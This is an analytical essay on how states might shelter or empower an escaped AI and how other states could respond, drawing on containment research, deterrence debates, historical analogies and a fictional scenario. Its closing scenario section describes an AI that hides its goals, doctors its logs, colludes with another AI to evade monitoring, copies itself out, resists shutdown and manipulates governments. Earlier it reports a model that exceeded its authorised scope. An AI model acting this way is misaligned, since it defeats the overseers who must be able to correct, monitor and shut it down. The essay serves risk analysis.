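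She is more worried about AIs that help decide what officials see. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director said that within a couple of years AI "co-workers" would help analysts draft their key judgments. An agency that used them might assess a warning about its AI by reading a summary that the same AI had written. This is mainly a danger of empowering, because no state would give that job to a fugitive AI that had just arrived.

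A state could use other AIs to check the system, since they could read far more of its work than people can. But a copy of the same model might share its goals and cover for it. Goldstein suggests using AIs with very different designs, which might find it harder to coordinate. A lagging power would probably have to use open models, and these would be weaker than the AI they were checking, because a government that already had equally strong models wouldn't have needed the deal.

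*Physical shutdown* depends least on the AI's honesty, since cutting the power doesn't require its consent. But it works only if no copy is running elsewhere and officials realise in time that they should act and are willing to do so. After a year, the AI might be defending the country's networks and running some of its factories, so switching it off would disrupt both. If the government accepted the deal because it feared a rival, shutting down the AI would also expose the country to that rival again. An official who planned to stop after a year would then have about as strong a reason to continue for another year as they had to start.

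The safeguards are still worth having, especially in combination, since an AI would have to defeat several at once. They would work best for a government that wanted a few modest services from a system only slightly better than its own. A government hoping to overtake a superpower would have to give up most of these safeguards. It would also be in a worse position than the local allies whom some conquerors later betrayed, because those allies could at least see how many soldiers the conquerors had.

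### How well do developers know their own models?

The companies that build AI should be better at this than any sponsor, since they have the training records and can examine a model throughout its development, but their experience in 2026 was mixed. In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do.

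OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Graves warns that even clear written reasoning isn't the same as the process inside the model, and that the model may come to write it for show too. Developers can also look inside the model, but Anthropic's tool provides only partial translations.

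The episode shows that control is hard even for a company with enormous resources and every reason to want an obedient product. But OpenAI found the problem before release and gave up a launch because of it, so AIs don't always fool their makers. A developer's tests can reveal bad behaviour, and the developer can act on the results.

But a model that openly exceeds its instructions is easier to catch than one that hides its aims, and the public can't hear about problems that developers fail to find. A sponsor would usually be in a worse position than OpenAI, because it would have the weights at most, and perhaps no record of how the AI was trained or what it did in earlier tests.

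A sponsor state would also find it harder to act on bad news about its AI. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it already had GPT-6 Astra to sell and had GPT-6.2 ready for AISI to test by December. A government that had taken in a fugitive AI to keep up with a rival would have only weaker models to go back to.

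## How would a sponsor shield the AI, and how could other states respond?

If a sponsor can't or won't switch off its AI, other governments have to decide whether to do it themselves. This would be fairly easy if the AI were on rented servers in a friendly country, since the cloud company could close the account and, if necessary, cut the power. It would be much harder if another government were guarding the data center.

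### What a sponsor adds

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, power, factories and robots as the infrastructure an advanced AI needs to operate worldwide. A rich sponsor could provide all of these and protect them with soldiers and air defences. Gruetzemacher also describes a short period just after an AI escapes, when it is highly capable but still depends on machines that people can identify. A sponsor could get the AI through that period by giving it a second set of machines to run on before anyone has found the first.

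Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are also building emergency brakes, but that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Even a brake that worked perfectly wouldn't stop a copy in a foreign government's data centre if engineers there had removed the brake.

The sponsor would not have to do anything to give the AI legal protection. American police can seize servers in Virginia with a warrant, but in another country they need that government's permission. The United Nations Charter forbids countries from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, which China, Russia and the United States can each veto. A small sponsor without a veto can benefit from a country that has one, as North Korea did in 2024 when Russia vetoed the renewal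 of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on it. The sponsor could also dispute the facts by saying that the AI was a national research project and that warnings about it were an excuse to hold the country back.

Some sponsors would also have nuclear weapons, including all three states on Shulman's list. A government would probably not start a nuclear war over a data centre, but an attacker could hardly be certain, especially if the sponsor might mistake the strike for the start of a larger war.

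An engineer can switch off a misbehaving system on suspicion alone, because a mistaken shutdown interrupts service for only a few hours. Once a state is shielding the AI, heads of government have to decide whether their suspicion justifies sanctions or war, and they need much better evidence. Some other countries might object to bombing a sovereign state even if they feared the AI.

Gruetzemacher divides containment into three classes by how much disruption it causes. The mildest affects no more than one data centre, the next shuts down groups of data centres and parts of networks, and the most severe cuts off power and production, probably harming billions of people. A cooperative host state could deal with many escaped AIs by closing one building. Other states that couldn't enter the country might have to start with more disruptive measures. Gruetzemacher leaves geopolitics out of his framework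 but notes that containment will require either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty".

Shelter also makes the AI easier to attack from the air, because a large data centre shows up in satellite photographs. An air force would have nothing to aim at if the AI were hidden on thousands of hacked computers.

### Evidence, diplomacy and sanctions

The mildest response is to show the sponsor evidence and ask it to shut the AI down. This takes little effort, but it works better if both sides already agree on what counts as a dangerous loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, found no common framework for analysing such incidents and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. According to the report, detection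 relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. A sponsor could therefore dismiss the evidence as the claim of a developer trying to recover its property.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) worry that vague definitions encourage false alarms, and they propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm, but less than the economic threshold the American government uses for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. Governments could use this scale to explain to each other how serious an incident was. But a fugitive AI that had behaved well since it arrived might not have done enough harm to count even as a deviation, and its accusers would be asking the sponsor to give up a valuable asset because of harm they predicted.

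Sanctions put more pressure on the sponsor, but they require help from the countries that trade with it. Advanced chips are a natural target because few companies can make them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose that governments treat these chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that named the recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips were where their owner claimed. The chips could also lock if they detected that they had been moved across a border.

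A cut-off stops the AI from expanding but doesn't switch off the chips it already has. That may be enough against a small country with no chip industry, because ordinary models might overtake the AI before it became very dangerous. China makes its own chips and could retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare-earth minerals during its trade dispute with the United States. New sanctions would take little away from North Korea. The threat of sanctions would probably work best on middle powers like India, which have a lot of ordinary trade to lose.

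### Sabotage

A saboteur needs to know where the AI is running and get access to it through a hacker or an insider. Hendrycks and colleagues compare sabotage of AI projects to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. Most of their examples concern an AI that is still in training. If someone quietly corrupts a training run, the developer may end up with a poor model and never learn why. A fugitive AI is already trained, so corrupting one copy achieves little if the sponsor keeps another on a disk in a vault. Sabotage could still reduce the number of copies that can run by damaging the power supply or the cooling system.

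Even this might not change much. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. The biggest constraint has been a shortage of human experts, which he expects AI to ease. That would help the attackers, but the sponsor would have an extremely capable AI defending its networks, with strong reasons to defend them well.

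### Strikes on data centres

Some people who fear superintelligence think states should be willing to bomb data centres. In 2023 Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on frontier AI and said its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. Soares told The Spectator that states should be prepared to do this as a last resort if diplomacy failed, even in a rogue state with nuclear weapons. Both were talking about countries that build dangerous AI, but the argument applies equally to a country that hosts it.

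Hitting a data centre is not especially difficult, as Iran showed in 2026 when its drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. They estimate that burying a very large one would take three to five times as long as building it normally and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. But they accept that smaller underground sites are much easier to engineer. A sponsor that mainly wanted help with hacking could put a modest number of machines in a tunnel.

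Destroying enough chips would be harder. On the rough estimate given earlier, India's 38,000 chips could run about 380,000 copies of an AI, so a strike that destroyed 90 per cent of a stock that size would leave enough chips to run about 38,000 copies. That would be too few for a scientific revolution, but enough to form a very large team of hackers.

Copies might also survive elsewhere. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that scatters pieces of its weights across ordinary people's devices, with a program that reassembles them once the emergency seems over. He warns that lifting containment before eliminating the AI would put everyone back where they started. After a strike, the attackers would therefore have to search the sponsor's territory, either with the consent of the government they had just bombed or by occupying the country.

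### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think threats of sabotage could keep the peace. A state that tries to dominate the others with AI will either gain a weapon they can't match or lose control of an AI that could kill everyone. Its rivals will therefore disable the project before it is finished, and since every state can foresee this, none should try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the superpowers are already in this situation.

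In the paper's example, rivals begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage, open cyber-attacks, physical strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain these steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyber-attack on a training run for the start of a general war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Rivals could inspect each other's data centres, perhaps using AI inspectors that would report only whether a site was following the rules.

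In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. AI development has no clear red lines, outsiders can't see much of it, and victims of sabotage may not know who did it or be able to retaliate. He also complains that the MAIM paper doesn't make clear whether it is predicting this system or recommending it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. MIRI points out that the scheme depends on states detecting dangerous progress in time to stop it.

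In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to the debate by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because no superpower would let a rival turn its lead into a permanent advantage. They add that the right stabilising measures could turn these threats into deterrence. This restatement of the case partly answers Wildeford's complaint, since Hendrycks and Khoja are predicting sabotage and recommending stable deterrence.

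The original paper already partly addresses visibility by noting that states can spy on each other, demand inspections and spot undeclared data centres from satellites. It is less convincing on attribution. Covert sabotage works best when the victim blames bad luck, but a government that does so hasn't learned that its rivals will punish it, and one that blames the wrong country may retaliate against that country.

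### Would it deter a sponsor?

MAIM is a poor fit for the sheltering case, since rivals could easily miss a finished AI running in an existing data centre.

Losing the AI is also a weaker penalty for a small sponsor than for a superpower. A superpower whose own AI project is sabotaged has wasted a fortune, but a small country that takes in a fugitive AI and only loses it again ends up roughly where it began. To deter such a sponsor, other states would have to threaten its economy or its government, which is far riskier if it has nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that clear threats have little value if "rogue regimes or extremist factions" acquire large numbers of chips, and they rely on chip controls to prevent that.

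Sabotage might even make an AI's offer more tempting. If rivals keep making a government's own projects fail, that government has lost the safer way to catch up. It would also badly need help defending its networks, which the AI could promise.

The threat is more credible when a superpower empowers its own AI, which is closer to the case MAIM was designed for. China and the United States each have valuable projects to lose and the means to damage the other's. But empowerment would still be hard to deter because rivals would struggle to detect it.

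### Measures of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examines three extreme responses to an AI that has already spread around the world. Vermeer chose them because the United States might be able to carry them out quickly and alone. He considers only cases in which the AI is an imminent threat to humanity or to the American government's survival.

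Nuclear explosions high above the Earth could create an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 of them to hit a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse. Ordinary building materials would protect many computers, and the attackers would have no practical way to find out beforehand how well the attack would work. The attack could also cripple the power supply that people would need to fight the AI, and it would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

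*A global internet shutdown* would be hard to carry out, because the internet has few central points and many of the companies that carry its traffic are outside the United States. The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses is a more practical target, since American organisations run nine of its twelve main parts and organisations in allied countries run the rest. But a clever AI might not need the directory. A shutdown would also seriously harm people who depend on the internet, and at best it would stop the AI from spreading without removing it.

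States could use two kinds of *specialised AI tools* against the rogue AI. One would copy itself to use up the computing power the rogue AI would otherwise take, and the other would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are still speculative. If the second kind were constrained enough for people to control safely, it might be too constrained to defeat the rogue AI, although it could run on whole data centres while the rogue AI relied on stolen machines.

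Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so governments should put more effort into prevention and plan joint responses before a crisis. With those plans in place, each country could take much less damaging local measures, such as cutting the power to its own data centres.

A sponsor could defeat local measures just by leaving the power on. It could probably defeat an internet shutdown too, by keeping its domestic network running and using satellites or cables to reach any other country that refused to take part. The countries that shut down would suffer most of the damage, while the AI kept running in the sponsor's data centres. The sponsor couldn't block an electromagnetic pulse, but it could shield its data centres and, if it had nuclear weapons, threaten to retaliate.

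A sponsor would find it hardest to completely defeat AI tools that hunt for copies of the sponsored AI and remove them. The sponsor would regard such a hunter as a cyber-attack, and could disconnect its data centres and use its own AI to fight it off. But the hunter might still remove copies from the rest of the world, leaving the sponsored AI dependent on a single government.

### When a rival might attack first

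In Fearon's account, a state might start a preventive war against a rising power. A government with a superhuman AI might rise faster than any power before it, and its rivals could reason that they had a few months left to win a war against it.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite two cases from the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was much weaker than China or the Soviet Union. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a small sponsor would have more reason to fear a preventive attack than a large one.

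The two-state model from earlier gives the same result. With a 10 per cent chance of betrayal, a government that refused the AI gets −130 if only its rival accepts, and −10 if both refuse. An attack that was certain to remove the AI would therefore be worth 120, and one with an even chance of success would be worth 60. Suppose that war with either sponsor would reduce the government's payoff by 20, and that war with a nuclear-armed sponsor would also carry a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange, which would reduce it by another 500. The expected loss from war is then 20 against a non-nuclear sponsor and 120 against a nuclear-armed one, so the government would gain from an attack with an even chance of success only if the sponsor had no nuclear weapons.

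In these examples, fear of the AI matters more than fear of the sponsor. If the chance of betrayal were 1 per cent, the same attack would be worth only 15, and the government should attack neither sponsor. If the chance were above about 22 per cent, it should attack even the nuclear-armed one. Someone who thinks betrayal is nearly certain, as Soares does with superintelligence, can therefore support bombing a nuclear power without being careless about nuclear war.

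These numbers are invented, and they assume that a failed attack does no harm beyond the war itself. But after one, the sponsor might remove any remaining restraints on the AI, because it would need all the help it could get.

Time pressure would add to the danger. Suppose the sponsor needed six months to spread copies of the AI around the country, and this would cut an attack's chance of success from 50 per cent to 10. The value of attacking would then fall from 60 to 12, which is less than the cost of even the smaller war. The rival would have to attack before it knew whether the AI was dangerous, or lose the option. A sponsor that understood this would hurry to spread the copies, and its rival would see the hurry as a sign of bad intentions. The sponsor could promise never to use the AI against anyone, but it couldn't prove that either it or the AI would keep the promise.

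If Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes are right, a rival's nuclear weapons would still deter a sponsor that had a far better AI. The sponsor would not become unbeatable, so its rival would have less reason to attack it. This reduces only the danger from the sponsor, because an AI that turned on everyone might not be deterred by the threat of retaliation.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States focus on surviving the arrival of human-level AI, whoever develops it first. It would make its own AI systems more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. A country that had done this could watch a sponsor for longer before deciding whether to act. Gruetzemacher recommends a different kind of resilience, such as secure supplies of food and medicine and backup power,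 so that leaders would be more prepared to order a drastic shutdown if they had to. He thinks governments could agree to these preparations more easily than to a pause in AI development.

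## What does history show about states that took dangerous partners for advantage?

Many rulers have taken on partners who might turn against them, or whom other countries wanted to punish. Some allied with a stronger newcomer, some armed rebels against a rival, and some protected wanted scientists to learn what they knew.

### Tlaxcala and the Spanish

Shulman told Patel that local allies made up most of the army with which the Spanish overthrew the Aztec empire, and that the Spanish gradually subjugated these allies too. He thought human factions pursuing their own ends might similarly do much of an AI's work for it.

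He was apparently drawing on *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project. It argues that a small force can conquer a far larger society with only somewhat better technology and diplomacy. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. For the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so the Spanish were at most roughly 1 per cent of the army.

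Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, an independent state surrounded by Aztec territory. An Aztec blockade had long kept it short of salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spanish for several weeks before making peace, so they had seen the horses, steel and guns. But they knew almost nothing about Spain or what thirty years of Spanish rule had done to the people of the Caribbean.

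In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spanish out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, where the Tlaxcalans could probably have killed them all. Aztec envoys proposed an alliance against the Spanish, and one Tlaxcalan commander wanted to accept, but the ruling lords chose Cortés. Tlaxcalans later testified that he had promised them a share of the spoils, control of neighbouring towns and freedom from tribute. The Tlaxcalans were bargaining with a newcomer who badly needed shelter, much as a government would be if a fugitive AI approached it.

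Kokotajlo says the Spanish later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties with them. Historians of colonial Mexico give a more mixed account. Tlaxcala kept its own council under Spanish rule, and its nobles won privileges such as the right to ride horses. In 1591 several hundred Tlaxcalan families settled the northern frontier in exchange for noble status and tax exemptions. But Tlaxcala lost its independence and had to send the crown maize every year despite the promise about tribute. Epidemics killed most of its people over the following century.

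The alliance may still have been Tlaxcala's best choice. Other towns had already joined Cortés, and more Spanish ships kept arriving, so refusing would not have kept the Spanish out of Mexico. In the two-state model, s, the chance that somebody else accepts, was close to 1.

### Disease and the limits of the sources

Several readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that European diseases were the main reason for the Spanish conquests. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, probably with a force that the Spanish governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés. By then Cortés had entered Tenochtitlan and taken the emperor hostage. Kokotajlo replied that the disease killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that the Aztecs still had a huge army when the city fell. He also pointed to Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European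 soldiers and without the help of an epidemic.

He conceded that disease might have made it easier for the Spanish to dominate their allies afterwards. This matters more here than the effect of disease on the battle, because the Tlaxcalans might have held the Spanish to more of their promises if fewer Tlaxcalans had died.

The troop numbers are rough, and many come from Spaniards who had reasons to exaggerate. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts presented exploitation as a just war. The Tlaxcalans also had an interest in how events were told, since they described their services when asking the king for privileges. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

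### Indian rulers and the East India Company

Patel suggested a second example, the British East India Company, which allied with some Indian rulers against others until it dominated the subcontinent. In 1757 Mir Jafar, a commander in the army of the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, secretly agreed to hold his troops back when the Company attacked and to pay it 10 million rupees, with more for its officers. In return, the Company would make him nawab. Robert Clive then won the Battle of Plassey with about 3,000 men against an army of perhaps 50,000, much of which never fought.

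Mir Jafar knew the Company, which had traded in Bengal for more than a century, but it had never governed a large Indian territory, so he had little reason to expect that it soon would. When he fell behind on his payments, the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, who later fought it and lost. By 1765 it had the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company's directors hadn't sent Clive to conquer Bengal, but their ambitions grew with their power, as Fearon's work on broken promises would predict.

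Later rulers could see what had happened in Bengal, and some made similar deals anyway. In 1798 the Nizam of Hyderabad, who had recently lost a war against the neighbouring Marathas, agreed to dismiss his French-officered troops and pay for a Company force instead. The next year his army helped the Company defeat and kill its enemy Tipu Sultan of Mysore. The Nizam gained land from Mysore, but by 1800 he had handed it to the Company to pay for the troops protecting him. His family stayed on the throne until 1948, but without control of Hyderabad's foreign policy. Awadh, another ally, gave the Company about half its territory in 1801, and the Company annexed the rest in 1856.

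Hyderabad is fairly strong evidence that an informed government would not always refuse. The Nizam had forty years of warnings and still preferred the East India Company to his neighbours. Tipu Sultan of Mysore resisted the Company and fared worse, partly because the Nizam had allied with it. But the Nizam was risking his independence, and he could reasonably expect his people to survive whatever the Company did.

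### Why governments arm rebels

Governments have also sponsored armed groups to weaken their rivals. Idean Salehyan, in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (2010), describes funding, harbouring and sponsoring rebels as one of the most common strategies states use against international enemies. It costs less than sending an army, and the sponsor can deny involvement.

*Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* (Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham, 2011) tests which rebel groups get foreign support, using a statistical analysis of new data on individual groups and their backers. It treats the government as a principal and the rebel group as its agent. The government is like an employer who can't watch an employee all day. Support requires a government willing to offer it and a group willing to accept its conditions.

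States were more likely to support rebels when the target government was an international rival. They were also more likely to do so when the rebels had a sympathetic population in another country, or when the target government was itself receiving foreign help. The last result looks like an arms race, in that one side's partner gives the other side a reason to find one.

Moderately strong groups were the most likely to get support. A very weak group has little to offer a sponsor, while a very strong one doesn't need a sponsor or have to accept its conditions. An AI that was useful to a government but still needed that government's data centres would be in a similar position to a moderately strong group.

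The finding about rivalry is this section's best statistical evidence that governments accept risky partners to hurt an enemy. But it is a correlation, and the risks were much smaller than those an AI could pose. A sponsor might expect embarrassment, retaliation or a few attacks at home, but very few of these groups could have destroyed the country that armed them.

### How often sponsors lose control

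Popovic (2014), in *Fragile Proxies*, studied rebel defection using data on sponsors and rebel groups from 1968 to 2012. He says that rebels often defect, but he counts a group as defecting if it defied its sponsor's orders, abandoned the fight or attacked the sponsor. These defections therefore include a good deal of ordinary disobedience as well as violent betrayal.

Pakistan had one of the worst experiences with a dangerous partner, Jaish-e-Mohammad, a militant group fighting India in Kashmir. In December 2001 the group's gunmen attacked the Indian parliament and brought the two countries close to war. According to Popovic, Pakistan's leader, Pervez Musharraf, did not know about the attack beforehand and was outraged. He banned the group and froze its accounts under American and Indian pressure. In December 2003 militants, some of them from Jaish, twice tried to assassinate him.

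India armed and trained the Tamil Tigers in the 1980s to fight the government of Sri Lanka. India later changed its policy and tried to restrain them. The Tigers clashed with Indian troops in Sri Lanka, and in 1991 they killed Rajiv Gandhi, a former Indian prime minister. A government that accepted an AI's help and later limited it might face the same danger.

Other clients behaved much better. South Africa backed Renamo, a rebel group in Mozambique, from 1980, and Popovic classes the group as loyal until the war ended. His main finding is that loosely organised groups defect more than centralised ones. *Fragile Proxies* (Popovic 2017), a journal article with the same title as the thesis, reached the same conclusion. Weak groups and those with ethnic ties to the sponsor were also more likely to defect, but having several sponsors made no difference.

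Popovic argues that centralised groups stay loyal because their leaders depend on the sponsor's money and their fighters have no other source of supplies. Copies of an AI might resemble a perfectly centralised group, since they could all have the same goals, but an AI with copies running in another country would depend less on its sponsor. If it did turn on its sponsor, its unity would make the betrayal more dangerous, because no faction would stay loyal.

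Sponsors can also suffer without being betrayed. The Taliban sheltered Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan from 1996. Al-Qaeda gave them money and fighters, and in September 2001 it assassinated their main Afghan opponent. The Taliban knew that sheltering bin Laden was dangerous, because he had publicly declared war on the United States and the UN Security Council had imposed sanctions to make them hand him over. Even after the attacks of 11 September, they defied the strongest country in the world by refusing to give him up, and an American-led invasion drove them from power within about two months. Of these cases, this is the closest to a state sheltering a fugitive AI.

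### Protecting scientists from prosecution

At the end of the Second World War, the United States wanted knowledge its enemies had gained through atrocities. Unit 731, a Japanese germ-warfare unit in occupied China, had killed thousands of prisoners in experiments. Its commander, Shiro Ishii, and his colleagues offered American investigators their results in exchange for protection from prosecution.

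Japanese personnel told the first American investigators that Unit 731, Japan's biological warfare unit, had not experimented on people. By 1947 the Americans knew that it had, and the Soviet Union was asking to question its former commander, Shiro Ishii. American officials judged that the unit's data was worth more to national security than a trial, which would also have made the data public. The United States gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity in exchange for the data and kept the arrangement secret. When the Soviet Union tried twelve other Japanese personnel in 1949, American officials dismissed the trial as propaganda.

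The United States got the data, but many later writers have doubted that it was worth much. The officials who approved the deal could not have known its value for certain, and their fear that Moscow would get the data made it seem more valuable.

Operation Paperclip brought roughly 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians to the United States, partly to keep them out of Soviet hands. President Truman's policy barred anyone who had been more than a nominal member of the Nazi party, so officials rewrote some files to get the people they wanted. The most famous recruit, Wernher von Braun, had been an SS officer, and many prisoners had died building his V-2 rockets. The Soviet Union took more than 2,000 German specialists in October 1946.

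Paperclip gave the United States most of what it wanted, including von Braun's work on the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon. None of the recruits tried to overthrow the government. American officials were accepting a moral wrong that mostly affected other people, which is easier than accepting a danger to oneself. Paperclip also shows how a government's own officials can undermine its rule against dangerous partners. Those who ran the programme wanted the scientists badly enough to get around the president's restrictions, and officials who wanted to loosen restraints on their own country's AI might behave similarly.

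### Refusal and cooperation

Some rulers have turned down a powerful partner even when they were losing. In early 1868 the last shogun of Japan, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, faced a rebellion, and the French minister in Japan urged him to fight on. Yoshinobu submitted to his opponents instead. One common explanation is that Japanese leaders had watched European powers exploit divisions in India and China, and feared that a long civil war would let those powers do the same in Japan. Yoshinobu lived until 1913, so surrender was much safer for him than it would be for the doomed dictator in the earlier model.

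A host can also change its mind. Sudan sheltered both bin Laden and the terrorist Carlos the Jackal in the early 1990s. It let France seize Carlos in 1994, and expelled bin Laden in 1996 under pressure from the United States and others. Sudan could give up both men without losing anything it needed to survive. But bin Laden moved to Afghanistan, so expelling him didn't protect anyone for long. An AI could move even more easily if it had copies elsewhere.

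The campaign against smallpox is the most encouraging example of rivals facing a common danger together. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it while they had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. The Soviet Union proposed worldwide eradication in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American, D. A. Henderson, led the intensified campaign that the World Health Organization began in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

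But eradication didn't require either of them to give up an advantage over the other, and everyone already agreed that smallpox was deadly. The Soviet Union also kept the virus as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior official in its biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said the military saw eradication as an opportunity because people would stop being vaccinated. A government could likewise support an international campaign against dangerous AI while secretly keeping a copy of the AI.

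### What carries over to AI

These cases make it hard to believe that every government would refuse a dangerous partner on principle. Tlaxcala, Hyderabad and the United States all had a rival in mind when they chose their partners, and several hosts knew a good deal about the partners they accepted. The cases are much weaker evidence on whether a government would accept a serious risk of human extinction, because none of these governments thought it was doing so.

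The partners also had limits that an AI might not have. Cortés couldn't copy himself, and his men needed local food and porters. Von Braun needed a salary, a laboratory and permission to stay in the country. Patel argued that a conqueror has a reason to keep people alive because much of a territory's value usually lies in its population. An AI with enough robots would not have that reason. The Tlaxcalans survived a broken bargain partly because the Spanish still needed their labour and soldiers.

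Some differences from these cases favour a state that hosts an AI. Engineers who held the AI's weights could copy and retrain it, which the Nizam couldn't do with the Company's officers. A modern government also knows much more about the risks of AI than the Tlaxcalans knew about Spain.

The choice of cases exaggerates how often such partnerships lead to conquest. Kokotajlo denied cherry-picking his conquerors and argued that they had few failures compared with their successes. But Afonso himself failed to capture Aden in 1513. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico alive.

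The statistical studies are less vulnerable to this problem because they compare many groups. Popovic started with a database of 169 armed conflicts between 1975 and 2009, of which 118 involved outside support. This suggests that states routinely back somebody else's fighters, but the database doesn't count the offers that governments turned down. A ruler who turned away a dangerous partner usually left little for historians to write about, so refusal may have been much more common than the famous cases suggest.

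## What have scenarios and crisis exercises found?

No government has ever responded to an offer from an AI, so several groups have explored how one might, either by writing fictional timelines or by asking people to play the governments involved.

A written scenario is evidence of what its author finds plausible, and an exercise is evidence of what a group of players will choose in a particular crisis. Neither can show how likely a real government is to make the same choice. If real governments would cooperate half the time, and players were equally likely to, four groups of players would still all cooperate about 6 per cent of the time by chance. Players are also not a random sample of governments. Scenarios and exercises are more useful for finding moves that nobody had considered and for identifying which assumption an outcome depends on.

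### A model that lets China steal it

The fullest fictional account of the offer is *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in early 2026. Most of it takes place in 2027, though that is not the group's median forecast for superhuman AI. The group thinks events would go much the same way in 2030 or 2035 if AI were improving very quickly by then.

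Three fictional American companies lead the race, and the best Chinese company, DeepCent, is more than six months behind. China steals a model from the leading American company, OpenBrain, and turns it into Deep-1. In September OpenBrain develops Agent-4, which has long-term goals of its own and knows its makers would object to them. It expects they may find out and shut it down.

Agent-4 could copy its weights to the outside world, but it keeps that as a last resort because it would then have little compute, no alibi and no powerful ally. It already does much of OpenBrain's security work, so it lets the next Chinese theft succeed, and even the hackers don't know they had help.

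DeepCent's engineers give the stolen weights to Deep-1 to study. Deep-1 is misaligned too, so it evades their monitoring, talks to Agent-4 and allies with it. China is now sheltering Agent-4, although nobody in its government has received an offer. This requires much less of a government than a bargain does, because officials only have to want a rival's model badly enough to steal it.

In October somebody leaks OpenBrain's internal warnings about Agent-4 to the New York Times. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, another American company's model, to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is dangerous. But Agent-4 has already doctored its own logs, and it points out anything that looks suspicious in Elara-3's records, so the human experts can't be sure which AI to believe. The White House decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and shuts it down, knowing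 that the United States may lose the race as a result.

Chinese experts read the published results with the help of Deep-1, which nudges them towards doubt. Most remain uncertain but lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is the better behaved of the two and that Washington condemned it for refusing to serve American dominance. Beijing discounts the warning as self-interested, as a distrustful rival would, with an AI adviser's help.

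Even so, DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 because it worries about sabotage and because its own improved model, now called Deep-2, is nearly as good. By then Agent-4 has copied itself to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud companies around the world.

### The offer to dozens of governments

On 5 November Agent-4 leaks its weights online, so that any government with enough compute can run it. Then it writes to the leaders of several dozen countries.

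Agent-4 admits that these countries have reason not to trust it, but says they should trust the United States even less. It claims that the Americans will build superintelligence within a year and reduce every other country to a client state. With its technology, it says, these countries could temporarily catch up with the United States and press the Americans to stop. They could monitor everything Agent-4 did and shut it down whenever they liked. If they declined, they would fall behind the countries that accepted. Agent-4 also tells leaders who seem open to temptation what it could do for them personally.

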